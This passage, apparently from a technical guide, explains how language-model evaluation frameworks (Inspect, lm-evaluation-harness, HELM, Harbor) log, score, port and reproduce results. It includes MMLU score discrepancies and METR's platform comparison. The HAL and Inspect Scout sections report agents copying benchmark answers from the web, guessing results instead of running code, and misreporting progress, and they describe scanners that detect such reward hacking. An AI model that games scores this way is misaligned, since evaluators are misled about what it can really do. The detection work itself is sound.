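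1. The evaluator loads the log and supplies the new mark, the editor's name and a reason.
2. Inspect adds the edit to the score's history, which still contains the original mark.
3. Inspect records the edit as an event in the sample and recalculates the overall metrics.
4. The evaluator saves the log.

There are also two commands for samples that shouldn't count as they stand. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 samples right, but in three of those it copied the answer from a website. The "exclude" command removes the three from the metrics, which gives 57 out of 97, or 58.8%. The "zero" command treats them as empty attempts, which normally gives 57 out of 100. The evaluator first reruns the samples with a solver that does nothing, and Inspect copies the scores from that run instead of entering zeros, presumably because doing nothing earns some credit on certain tasks.

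These histories help honest evaluators keep track of corrections, but they are weak protection against tampering, because a log is an ordinary file. Someone with permission to change it could replace a score without recording the edit.

### What transcripts reveal that scores hide

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness for running agents at scale and examining what they did. To join the leaderboard (HAL), an agent needs only a Python function that receives a task's input and returns its answer. The harness can run the agent on the evaluator's computer, in Docker or on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once. A tool called Weave records each model call and its token use. The researchers ran agents 21,730 times, across nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. These runs cost about $40,000 and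 produced logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

Some of the results needed only scores and costs. On a web navigation benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Most combinations were run only once. Even if effort made no difference, at least half of the comparisons should come out this way by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that extra reasoning often didn't help these 2025 models than that it harmed them.

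To examine the agents' behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that the user describes. GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming), CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) and the airline tasks in tau-bench. It found several kinds of behaviour that a score can't show:

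| Benchmark | Behaviour | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | The agent found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face or in a paper | A copied answer earns the same mark as a researched one |
| AssistantBench | The agent tried to abstain and explained why | The benchmark treated the explanation as an answer |
| CORE-Bench | The agent guessed a result instead of running the research code | A correct guess earns full marks |
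| tau-bench | The agent charged the wrong credit card | The mark is the same as for a harmless failure |

The first row covers eight cases, but finding an answer isn't always cheating. In two of the three cases the paper describes in detail, the agent came across the benchmark's data or answer and carried on without using it. A reader can tell these agents from one that copied only by reading the transcript.

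Docent also revealed the overlap between tau-bench's test questions and the worked examples in its official few-shot agent. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent and had to discard the results. They could not have spotted the leak from the scores alone, since a leak like this just makes a model look better.

Other failures came from the test environment. A crashed browser, missing file or similar obstacle appeared in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode and 40% on CORE-Bench. Fixing the environment might not have turned all of those failures into successes, since 28% of the successful runs on SciCode also met an obstacle, and an agent that got past one might have failed later. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the fault and restart each run from the point of failure, which they couldn't afford.

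Agents that checked their own work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This could be because checking helps, or because an agent on an easy task has more steps left to check its work.

GPT-5's flags were mostly accurate. People agreed with 87% of the 49 they reviewed on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on tau-bench. But the reviewers looked only at flagged transcripts, so nobody knows how many cases GPT-5 missed. They also reviewed flags about following instructions and checking work, not about cheating, so the count of eight has less support than these percentages suggest.

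### Tools for reading transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs built an open-source tool for this work called Inspect Scout. As UK AISI explains, users write "scanners", functions that take part of a transcript and return a result. A simple scanner might search for the phrase "command not found" to find sandboxes with missing software. A scanner that judges whether an agent misreported its progress needs a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can split transcripts that are too long for the model to read at once. It also accepts logs from other systems, including Weave and Claude Code.

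A scanner that uses a model has the same weakness as a model-graded scorer, so it needs testing on transcripts that people have labelled. NIST, the US standards agency, worked with the UK institute on guidance in which the evaluator writes a scanner, compares its results with human judgements, and repeatedly revises and retests it. Kapoor and colleagues worked in a similar way, starting with a simple question for each kind of behaviour and often expanding it into a decision tree. The labelled set should include ordinary transcripts as well as suspicious ones, because otherwise the test can't reveal missed cases.

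Scout can also run as part of an evaluation. In UK AISI's example, a scanner for reward hacking (earning marks without doing the intended work) runs alongside the usual scorer. Inspect stores both results in the log's scores, so readers can compare how often an agent appeared to cheat with how often it succeeded.

Docent can also read Inspect logs. Its developer, Transluce, provides a converter that turns each sample into one "agent run" and keeps the target, repeat number and scores. An evaluator can therefore run two tools on the same log and look first at the transcripts where their results differ.

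### A shared format for results

Tools that read several log formats still leave people with thousands of scores in papers and on leaderboards that they can't easily combine. Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, has a common format for these results and a public database. Each record contains:

- who produced the result, and whether they also developed the model
- which model they tested and how they reached it
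- the generation settings
- each metric's value, and whether a higher or lower value is better

An optional second file holds the individual samples. The project has converters for logs from HELM, the lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

A common format makes missing information easy to count. About 98% of the results don't include the provider or service that ran the model. Most of the records (71%) come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, so the 98% figure mainly reflects how papers report results. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, 73% of results were missing the provider and 77% the temperature.

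The format also prevents false comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on the same text, one program reports a perplexity of 5.47 and another 8.79. The total log-likelihood is identical, but the first program divides it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words. Someone who compared the two figures because both are called perplexity might conclude that compressing the model had made it much worse.

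Records of individual samples help explain why two runs disagree when the reason is less obvious. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with HELM's published records. On one reasoning test, Pythia's published replies were empty and scored zero, while its new replies contained text and earned some marks. On another benchmark, the two runs had selected different questions, although they used the same recipe. Average scores alone would have shown a gap in both cases but not its cause.

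Converting a log can lose information or add mistakes. If a sample from the lm-evaluation-harness has no numerical score, the converter enters a zero and labels the answer incorrect. For written answers, it keeps only the first reply, so the converted file can't be used to study repeated replies. Anything odd in a converted record is best checked against the original log.

The database handles corrections more strictly than an Inspect log does. Nobody can rewrite a result after the maintainers accept it. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays visible with a label. If two valid evaluations disagree, the database keeps both. LLaMA 65B, for example, has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 from different harnesses.

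### The risks of sharing logs

Publishing a full log also publishes the benchmark's questions and answers. A later agent with web access could find them, as happened on AssistantBench, or a developer could include them in training data by accident. One compromise is to publish each sample's identifier and score without the text. Other researchers could then compare models question by question, but they couldn't check the scoring or read the transcripts.

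Logs can also contain private information. An agent's transcript includes the files and web pages the agent read, and Inspect stores full copies of images by default. UK AISI warns that an optional setting that adds the values of variables to error traces can expose API keys, and recommends using it only to investigate a particular fault.

Downloaded logs pose a different danger, because some commands may run code that a log names. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that rescoring can run the task file named in the log and use the model address recorded there. Rescoring a malicious log could therefore run harmful code, or send transcripts and perhaps an API key to an attacker's server.

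Since 28 October 2026, Inspect no longer imports the files listed in a log when a user edits or recovers it, unless the user states that the log is trusted. On 31 October, the `inspect score` command stopped importing files that a log lists as scorers, and it now prints what it loads. If users choose their own scorer, Inspect also doesn't import the log's task file to rebuild the metrics. Inspect still uses the models recorded in the log, so a user who doubts a log's origin should also specify the model and its address.

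## How lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect and other frameworks divide the work

Every major framework has code for the six jobs, but the jobs' names and boundaries differ. The table shows the class, setting or file that does each job in four frameworks. Harbor, the newest of the four, runs agents in sandboxes and comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark.

| Component | lm-evaluation-harness | Inspect | HELM | Harbor |
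|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | `dataset_path` and related fields in the task file | `Dataset`, made of `Sample` objects | `Scenario` | One folder per task, with `instruction.md` and an `environment` folder |
| Model adapter | `LM` | `ModelAPI` | `Client` | The LiteLLM library, or the agent's own code |
| Solver | None; `doc_to_text` in the task file writes the prompt | `Solver` or `Agent` | `Adapter`, configured by an `AdapterSpec` | The agent chosen with `--agent` |
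| Runner | `evaluate()` | `eval()` | `Runner` and `Executor` | `harbor run` |
| Scorer | `Task.process_results()`, or `Scorer` in the 0.5 preview | `Scorer` | `Metric` | The task's `tests` folder |
| Logger | A results file and optional sample files | `EvalLog` | `scenario_state.json` and `stats.json` | `result.json` for each attempt |

The word "adapter" means different things in different frameworks. HELM's `Adapter` writes the prompt, and a Harbor adapter converts an existing benchmark into Harbor's format. Unlike a model adapter, neither one calls a model.

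### One multiple-choice task in both main frameworks

HellaSwag, the test of common sense about physical situations, makes a short example. This is a minimal task file for the lm-evaluation-harness:

```yaml
task: hellaswag_demo
dataset_path: Rowan/hellaswag
test_split: validation
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "{{ctx}}"
doc_to_choice: "{{endings}}"
doc_to_target: "{{label}}"
```

The Inspect version, without its import lines, is a few lines of Python:

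```python
def to_sample(row):
    letter = "ABCD"[int(row["label"])]
    return Sample(input=row["ctx"], choices=row["endings"], target=letter)

@task
def hellaswag_demo():
    data = hf_dataset("Rowan/hellaswag", split="validation",
                      sample_fields=to_sample)
    return Task(dataset=data, solver=multiple_choice(), scorer=choice())
```

The lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect load the same HellaSwag questions but present them to the model differently. One question describes pet groomers demonstrating their work and offers four possible endings. The lm-evaluation-harness uses the cloze style, taking the ending with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, while Inspect labels the endings with letters and reads the model's written choice. Mistral-7B's scores in these two styles differed by 22 points on ARC, so HellaSwag results from the two frameworks may not be comparable.

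In the first file, the task defines the prompt. The `doc_to_text` line sets the text the model receives before each ending, so an author would add an instruction such as "Complete the description:" there. In Inspect, the sample holds only the raw text, and the `multiple_choice()` solver adds the instructions and the letters.

In lm-evaluation-harness, the task also sets the request type. Because the task file sets `output_type` to `multiple_choice`, it works only with a model adapter that can return log-likelihoods. Inspect's task needs only text, which every adapter can return.

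In Inspect, the solver and scorer are less separate than they appear in the code. After the model replies, the `multiple_choice()` solver finds the letter in the text and stores the selected option, and the `choice()` scorer only compares that selection with the target. Replacing the solver with plain `generate()` and keeping the scorer would leave no stored selection, so every answer would probably count as wrong.

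### What each design makes easy and hard

A task file for the lm-evaluation-harness is easy to share because it contains both the prompt wording and the data source. The log-likelihood method suits models without chat training, which may not follow an instruction to answer with a letter. The harness turns every question into requests before the model answers any, so it can group similar requests to use the hardware efficiently.

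The same design doesn't suit agents well, because the request for an agent's fifth turn depends on the first four, so the harness can't prepare it in advance. In Inspect, the author can switch to an agent by changing the `solver` argument and adding a sandbox, without changing the dataset. The drawback of Inspect's approach is that the task file doesn't show the whole prompt. The default wording of `multiple_choice()` is part of the Inspect package, so an upgrade could change the prompt even if nobody edits the task.

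The frameworks also differ in how bugs spread. When each task has its own prompt code, each can have its own mistakes. The release notes for version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list several fixes for mistakes of this kind. The prompt for RACE, a reading test, had omitted the body of the question, and the code that prepared GPQA had corrupted answers that contained brackets. A mistake in Inspect's shared solver could affect every multiple-choice task, but one correction would fix them all.

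The lm-evaluation-harness is now moving towards shared prompts as well. According to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, version 0.5 adds "formats", ready-made prompt styles that a task can use instead of writing its own. The task file then only specifies which columns hold the question, the choices and the answer. A user can compare the cloze and lettered styles by running `my_task@cloze` and `my_task@mcqa`, without editing the file. Because the same task can run in different formats, anyone publishing a score has to name the format along with the task.

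### The new Scorer class

Version 0.5 moves scoring out of the task too. In version 0.4, the task object scores results with `Task.process_results()` and combines them with `Task.aggregation()`, while separate code manages the filters that extract answers. The new `Scorer` class handles all of these steps, from filtering the replies to calculating the final figure.

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* introduces the `Scorer` class in 0.5.0.dev1, a preview release that users have to request by its exact version number. The notes for the stable version 0.4.12, released on 11 May 2026, describe a new way of loading tasks but don't mention `Scorer`. Users who follow the new documentation after an ordinary installation may therefore not find the class.

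An example in EleutherAI's *lm_eval.scorers* runs code written by the model and compares its output with a reference. It uses a short class whose `score` method receives the reference answer and the model's replies. The class doesn't depend on the prompt or the dataset, so any task that produces code can reuse it, and a programmer can test it on a few invented replies without running a model. A task author who needs more control can override a different method, which receives all the samples together and can send them to a grader model in one batch.

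The task still specifies its scorer, by name or through its format. This is useful because a scorer that checks for a single letter must be paired with a prompt that calls for a single-letter answer. Existing task files continue to work.

If a metric has no rule for combining marks across samples, the new code logs an error and takes the mean. The error message warns that the mean is incorrect for measures such as perplexity, but the run still finishes and reports a number. The run does stop if a sample has several marks and the metric has no rule for reducing them to one, although the accompanying description says that it will continue with the first mark.

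### HELM's adaptation methods

HELM, like Inspect, separates the data from how the model is prompted. A scenario supplies the questions, and an adaptation method turns them into prompts. For multiple choice, the "joint" method lists the options together and has the model answer with a letter, while the "separate" method compares the options by token probabilities.

HELM's developers used the joint method for a later MMLU leaderboard because some APIs, such as Claude 3's, don't return token probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang describe trying to give every model the same prompt, with the same five worked examples for each subject, but they had to make exceptions. Claude 3 answered in full sentences, so they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. Claude 2's API rejected any prompt that didn't follow Anthropic's conversation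 format.

They then compared their scores for 25 models with those the developers had published. For 18 of the models, the two scores were within two points of each other. The largest gap was for Claude 2.1, which scored 73.5% in HELM against a published 78.5%.

All eight models available only through an API scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 models with downloadable weights scored higher. The API-only models may have scored lower because their developers had used prompts that suited them. Mai and Liang also point out that the published results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from private versions of the models, which outsiders couldn't test. The comparison can't show how much either reason contributed.

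### Harbor's task folders

Harbor separates the agent from the benchmark. With a common format, connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents takes 102 pieces of code, one for each benchmark and one for each agent, rather than 1,760, one for each pair. A user can name the dataset, agent and model separately in one command, as LiteLLM's *Harbor* shows with Terminal-Bench, Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.1.

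*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harbor task as an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The solution has no counterpart among the six components. It is an answer supplied as correct, which Harbor can run in place of an agent to check that the task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. On SWE-bench Pro, the supplied solutions passed 97% of the 731 tasks. Fifteen solutions were invalid, and another nine tasks timed out.

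This design is awkward for simple questions. In Harbor's version of GPQA Diamond, the agent works in a container and has to write its chosen letter to a file, which a script then checks. This is a third kind of multiple-choice test, in which an agent may be marked wrong because the file is missing. Tools can also make questions easier. On Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, agents that wrote code scored substantially higher than models that answered directly. Harbor scores for question-and-answer benchmarks therefore shouldn't be compared with scores from single replies.

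Harbor is much better suited to comparing agents. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both the general-purpose scaffold Terminus-2 and its developer's own scaffold. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.087. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and this wide range accounts for much of the difference between the two gaps. Among models of similar strength, the scaffold could easily matter more. On a set of 82 hard tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 23 with OpenAI's Codex and 16 with Terminus-2.

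### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developers' own paper. The leaderboard used the lm-evaluation-harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the original code from the Berkeley group that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares both implementations of MMLU, and a third from HELM, on the same models.

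All three versions used the same questions and put five worked examples before each one. They differed in wording and in what counted as the model's answer:

| | Original | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
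| The model's answer | The most probable of the letters A to D | The text the model writes, which should be a letter | The most probable full option, including its letter and text |

Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model gives B a higher probability than A, C or D but gives the word "Zygote" a higher one still. The original code marks the model right because it compares only the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would write "Zygote". The lm-evaluation-harness instead compares the probabilities of the four complete options, so it could mark the model right or wrong.

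These are the scores:

| Model | Original | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

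LLaMA-65B scored nearly 15 points lower in the lm-evaluation-harness than in the other two implementations. Falcon-40B lost much less and moved from third place to first. Falcon-7B, which ranked last with the original code, overtook LLaMA-7B. Someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested the copy in the harness might have compared its score with the published one and concluded that the training had failed.

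#### Which component made the difference

The questions and the models were the same, so neither can explain the gaps. The solver sets the prompt wording, although in lm-evaluation-harness the task does this. What counts as an answer depends on both the model adapter, which has to return letter probabilities, written text or the log-likelihood of a whole option, and the scorer, which compares the candidates.

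The original and HELM differ in the "Question:" label and in how they get a letter from the model. Their scores are never more than 2.4 points apart, so the two changes together had little effect on these models, though their separate effects could have been larger and cancelled out. With an identical prompt, the original method should never score lower than HELM's, because a letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters. Yet five of the eight models scored higher in HELM, which suggests that something else raised their HELM scores relative to the original. It may have been the label, the order of the worked examples, which Hugging Face says can vary, or the way each program averaged the 57 subjects.

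The much larger gap with the lm-evaluation-harness is harder to attribute to one cause, because the prompt and the scoring rule changed together. The harness's prompt lacked the subject line and added "Choices:", and its scorer compared whole options instead of letters. The scoring rule is more likely to be the main cause, because the three weakest models rose from about chance level to well above it while the strongest fell. That would make sense if the weak models could pick out some correct answers by their text but couldn't match them to letters, as the older models in the ARC comparison apparently couldn't. But Hugging Face ran only three of the nine possible combinations of wording and scoring rule. Running the harness's wording with the original scoring rule would have largely separated the two effects.

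Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU implementation in the lm-evaluation-harness to follow the original method and match its scores, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. This made the results comparable, but because the rewrite aimed to copy the whole method, it didn't show which difference had mattered most.

Hugging Face also asked whether one version was best, and considered preferring the one that gave models the highest average score. It took this to be the original, but in its own table HELM's average is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). The gap is too small to justify choosing either version.

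### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR handled a similar change more carefully in January 2026, when it moved its main evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It uses these evaluations to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR was also expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228. If it had published only the new estimates, readers couldn't have told whether a change came from the tasks or the platform. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) therefore includes a comparison in which five models attempted the old tasks on both platforms:

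| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The estimates are very uncertain, even where the differences look large. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. Such intervals are too wide for judging the move because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both platforms used the same tasks. METR therefore compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the apparent gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant.

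METR's explanation is that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better. This is plausible, but the scaffold and the platform changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Running the same scaffold on both platforms would test the explanation.

The difference may also be less general than the paired test suggests. When METR ran three models on the new collection, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. GPT-4o's was still slightly shorter in Inspect, at 5 minutes compared with 6 in Vivaria.

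The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 in the new version. Moving to Inspect while keeping the old tasks had lowered it to 270, so the rise probably came from the new tasks or from random variation. METR draws the same conclusion about the changes in its estimates generally, attributing only a small share of them to the new platform.

### Parity tests for ported benchmarks

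Porting a benchmark, or rewriting it for another framework, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Harbor's developers had ported more than 80 benchmarks by May 2026. They run a parity test on each one to check that the original and the port give similar scores. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* lists the results file, `parity_experiment.json`, as part of every adapter.

Shi and colleagues describe the procedure. They run the same agent and model on both versions, with the same tools, prompt and settings, normally three times each. They then calculate each version's mean score and its standard error:

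SE = s / √k

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of runs. The port passes if the difference between the two means is consistent with their standard errors. If it fails, the developers look for the fault and repeat the test.

Three runs per side are enough to detect only fairly large faults. If the scores on each side vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, each mean has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the difference between the means has a standard error of 2.4 points. With the usual margin of about two standard errors, a port that really shifted scores by 4 points would pass more often than not.

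An extreme example is RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend existing AI research. In *RExBench*, Edwards reports that an agent completed one of the two ported tasks in all three runs in Harbor and in two of three runs in the original. This result is consistent with a perfect port, but also with one that is considerably easier than the original.

#### What the tests compare

Many benchmarks for single replies have no agent to run, so the developers add one to a copy of the original benchmark and compare that copy with the Harbor port. This checks that the port preserved the questions and grading, but it doesn't show that Harbor's scores match the published ones, which came from models without tools.

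Some ports rely on a chain of two tests. QuixBugs, a set of small programs that each contain one bug, had already been ported to Terminal-Bench's older format. One test compared the original with that older port using Claude Code, and another compared the older port with Harbor's version using Codex. Small differences can add up across the two tests, and a fault in the older port that affects only Codex could go undetected in both.

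The port of GAIA2, which tests agents in simulated apps, passed its checks but was still broken. All 800 reference solutions passed, and the parity test covered 100 tasks, with two runs on each side. Reviewers later examined four tasks on which leading models had done badly. In all four, the port never triggered the simulated events that the tests were waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

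This is probably because the parity test used GAIA2's own default agent, which Harbor can run in the benchmark's native mode. General agents such as Claude Code reach the apps through a separate connection. If the fault was in that connection, running the reference solutions or the default agent would not have revealed it. A parity test therefore supports a port only for the kind of agent tested.

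A port that matches the original benchmark also keeps its faults. One SWE-bench Pro task checks for exact names and log messages that its instructions never mention, so a correct repair can fail in both the original and a faithful port. Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third of them as broken.

Sometimes the new framework can't reproduce part of the original. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, includes a tool that lets the agent try out the app as a user would. The original runs this tool outside the agent's reach. Harbor has no equivalent, so its port puts the tool and its tests in the same environment as the agent. Some agents might read those files, but a parity test wouldn't reveal any effect if the agent it used never looked at them.

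### Running one framework's tasks inside another

Developers can avoid some of this work by connecting frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of benchmarks for Inspect, includes many that run through `inspect_harbor`, a package that lets Inspect users run tasks in Harbor's format. Other projects run Harbor through their own commands. Marin's *Harbor evaluation* describes a launcher that starts the model, passes its address to Harbor and converts the finished attempts into Marin's records.

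The connection saves people from porting each benchmark again, but it can also change the results. Harbor's parity tests compare the original benchmark with Harbor's version under Harbor's runner. If Inspect runs the same task folder with its own agent, limits and error handling, the parity tests are still some evidence that the task matches the original, but they don't cover those parts of Inspect. Running a few tasks in both Harbor and Inspect with the same agent would be a sensible check.

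NVIDIA rebuilt one of the lm-evaluation-harness's methods, ranking options by log-likelihood, in its own evaluator. In *Scorers*, NVIDIA promises parity with the original, and the requests follow the same pattern, but the length-normalised score differs slightly. NVIDIA divides by the number of bytes, while the lm-evaluation-harness divides by the number of characters. The two counts are equal in plain English text but not in Russian, where each letter takes two bytes.

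Suppose a Russian question has a four-letter word and a four-digit year among its options, with log-likelihoods of −6 and −5. The year scores higher per character (−1.25 against −1.5), but the word scores higher per byte (−0.75 against −1.25), because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in UTF-8 and a digit takes one. Only questions that mix scripts like this are likely to be affected, so the difference would never show up in an English test set.

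Catalogues that combine frameworks can also list different tests under one name. The Inspect catalogue has two entries for SWE-bench Verified, one written for Inspect and one from Harbor, each with 500 samples. For Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended computer science problems, Inspect's version has 238 samples and Harbor's, which leaves out the research problems, has 172. SWE-bench Pro appears twice with the same 731 tasks, but one version hides the project's version history and blocks access to GitHub. Similar restrictions lowered a model's score considerably in Cursor's test, so anyone who reports a SWE-bench Pro result from this catalogue should give the entry's full name.

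## Why reproducible results depend on separate, logged components

"Reproducing a result" can mean rescoring the stored outputs, rerunning the same configuration to get new outputs, or rebuilding the evaluation from its description. If someone reports only that a score "reproduced", readers can't tell which one was done. The difference matters because neither rescoring nor rerunning would probably reveal a faulty scorer.

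### Rescoring, rerunning and rebuilding

| Activity | What is new | What the record must contain | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | The marks | Outputs, targets, and the scorer's code and settings | Exact with fixed rules, close with a grader model |
| Rerunning | The outputs and the marks | All of the above, plus the data, model, provider, prompts, settings, scaffold, environment and limits | Within the normal variation between runs |
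| Rebuilding | The code, the outputs and the marks | A description that a stranger could implement, ideally with some marked outputs to test against | Often within a few points, sometimes much worse |

If rescoring with fixed rules gives a different score, the scorer, the targets or the log has changed. A grader model is less predictable, so evaluators also need to record the grader's prompt and outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep these "judge logs" alongside the logs of the model under test. Anyone can then recalculate the score from the original grades, even if the provider has withdrawn the grader model.

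A rerun is unlikely to produce exactly the same score. In the earlier example of 500 questions, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variation between replies alone gives each score a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or 2.6 points, so about 1 in 20 pairs of runs will differ by more than 5 points. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

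Rebuilding is the hardest test to pass and the most informative, because new code is less likely to contain the old code's mistakes. HELM's MMLU scores were mostly within two points of the developers' own figures, which is a reasonable standard for a careful rebuild. The 15-point gap for LLaMA-65B in 2023 shows how much scores can differ when two programs define "the model's answer" differently. Without logs from both programs, people who find such a gap can only guess at its cause.

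### Tracing a change to one component

If two runs differ in only one component, and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, that component caused the difference. If the runs differ in two components, the scores alone don't show which one was responsible. Separate components let an evaluator change one without changing the rest, and the log shows whether the rest stayed the same.

Suppose a score falls from 70 to 64 after an upgrade that changed both the prompt and the scorer. If the logs contain the outputs from before and after, the evaluator can apply both scorers to both sets without calling the model again:

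| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 70 | 67 |
| New prompt | 68 | 64 |

The new scorer lowers the score by 3 points on the old outputs and by 4 on the new ones. The new prompt lowers it by 2 or 3 points, depending on the scorer. The scorer therefore accounts for at least half of the 6-point drop. The evaluator can then look at the outputs whose scores changed.

This would be much harder if the same code wrote the prompt and scored the reply. Someone would first have to separate the two functions, and might introduce new mistakes. If nobody had kept the old outputs, filling in the table would also require rerunning the old prompt on a model that the provider may have changed since.

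### A ranking that depends on the scaffold

In that example, each change had nearly the same effect whatever happened to the other component. Models and scaffolds are often less convenient. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds, with enough tasks that chance hardly matters:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 58 |

A beats B by 60 to 50 in scaffold 1, and B beats A by 58 to 50 in scaffold 2. A's average is 55 and B's is 54, but weighting the scaffolds equally is arbitrary. If scaffold 1 has weight w and scaffold 2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 50 + 10w and B scores 58 − 8w, so A leads only when w is above 8/18, or about 44%. Any ranking of A and B therefore depends on the choice of scaffold or weights.

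The four scores average 54.5. Knowing the model shifts the predicted score by only 0.5 points, and knowing the scaffold shifts it by another 0.5. The particular pairing shifts it by a further 4.5 points, an effect statisticians call an interaction. For model A in scaffold 1, the sum is 54.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 60.

Separating the components lets an evaluator find an interaction between model and scaffold, though it doesn't remove it. A benchmark that used only scaffold 1 would show A leading by 10 points and miss the reversal under the other scaffold. If B had scored 50 and 45 instead, A would lead under both scaffolds, and the evaluator could reasonably report that A leads without choosing one scaffold over the other.

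### How far real scaffolds agree

The tau-bench results for three models hinted at such reversals, but covered only 15 tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues looked for them on a much larger scale, reusing 29,923 agent runs from HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and at least one built for that benchmark, and many combinations are missing.

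Each run either solves its task or fails. For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold

Here p is the probability of solving the task. The left side is the log-odds of p, which has no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added together. The task term is low for a hard task, and the model×scaffold term is high for a model that suits a scaffold unusually well. The researchers assumed that each kind of term follows a normal distribution centered on zero, and they estimated the variance of each distribution. Because the data are sparse, they used Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each variance.

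They then calculated how well two scaffolds would agree about the order of the models on the same n tasks:

R = (V(model) + V(task×model)/n) / (V(model) + V(task×model)/n + V(model×scaffold) + V(rest)/n)

V stands for variance, and V(rest) is the variance that the other terms don't explain. The numerator contains the differences between models that both scaffolds would show, and the denominator adds the differences that depend on the scaffold. R works like a correlation, so it is 1 if the scaffolds agree perfectly and near 0 if one scaffold's ranking barely predicts the other's. R leaves out the scaffold term because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

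These are the lowest and highest of the nine results:

| Benchmark | Agreement between scaffolds (R) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineMind2Web (using live websites) | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 |

The OnlineMind2Web estimate is based on 13 models and two scaffolds, and its interval ranges from almost no agreement to moderate agreement. But that interval doesn't overlap with the one for CORE-Bench Hard, so the scaffold very probably affects rankings more on OnlineMind2Web.

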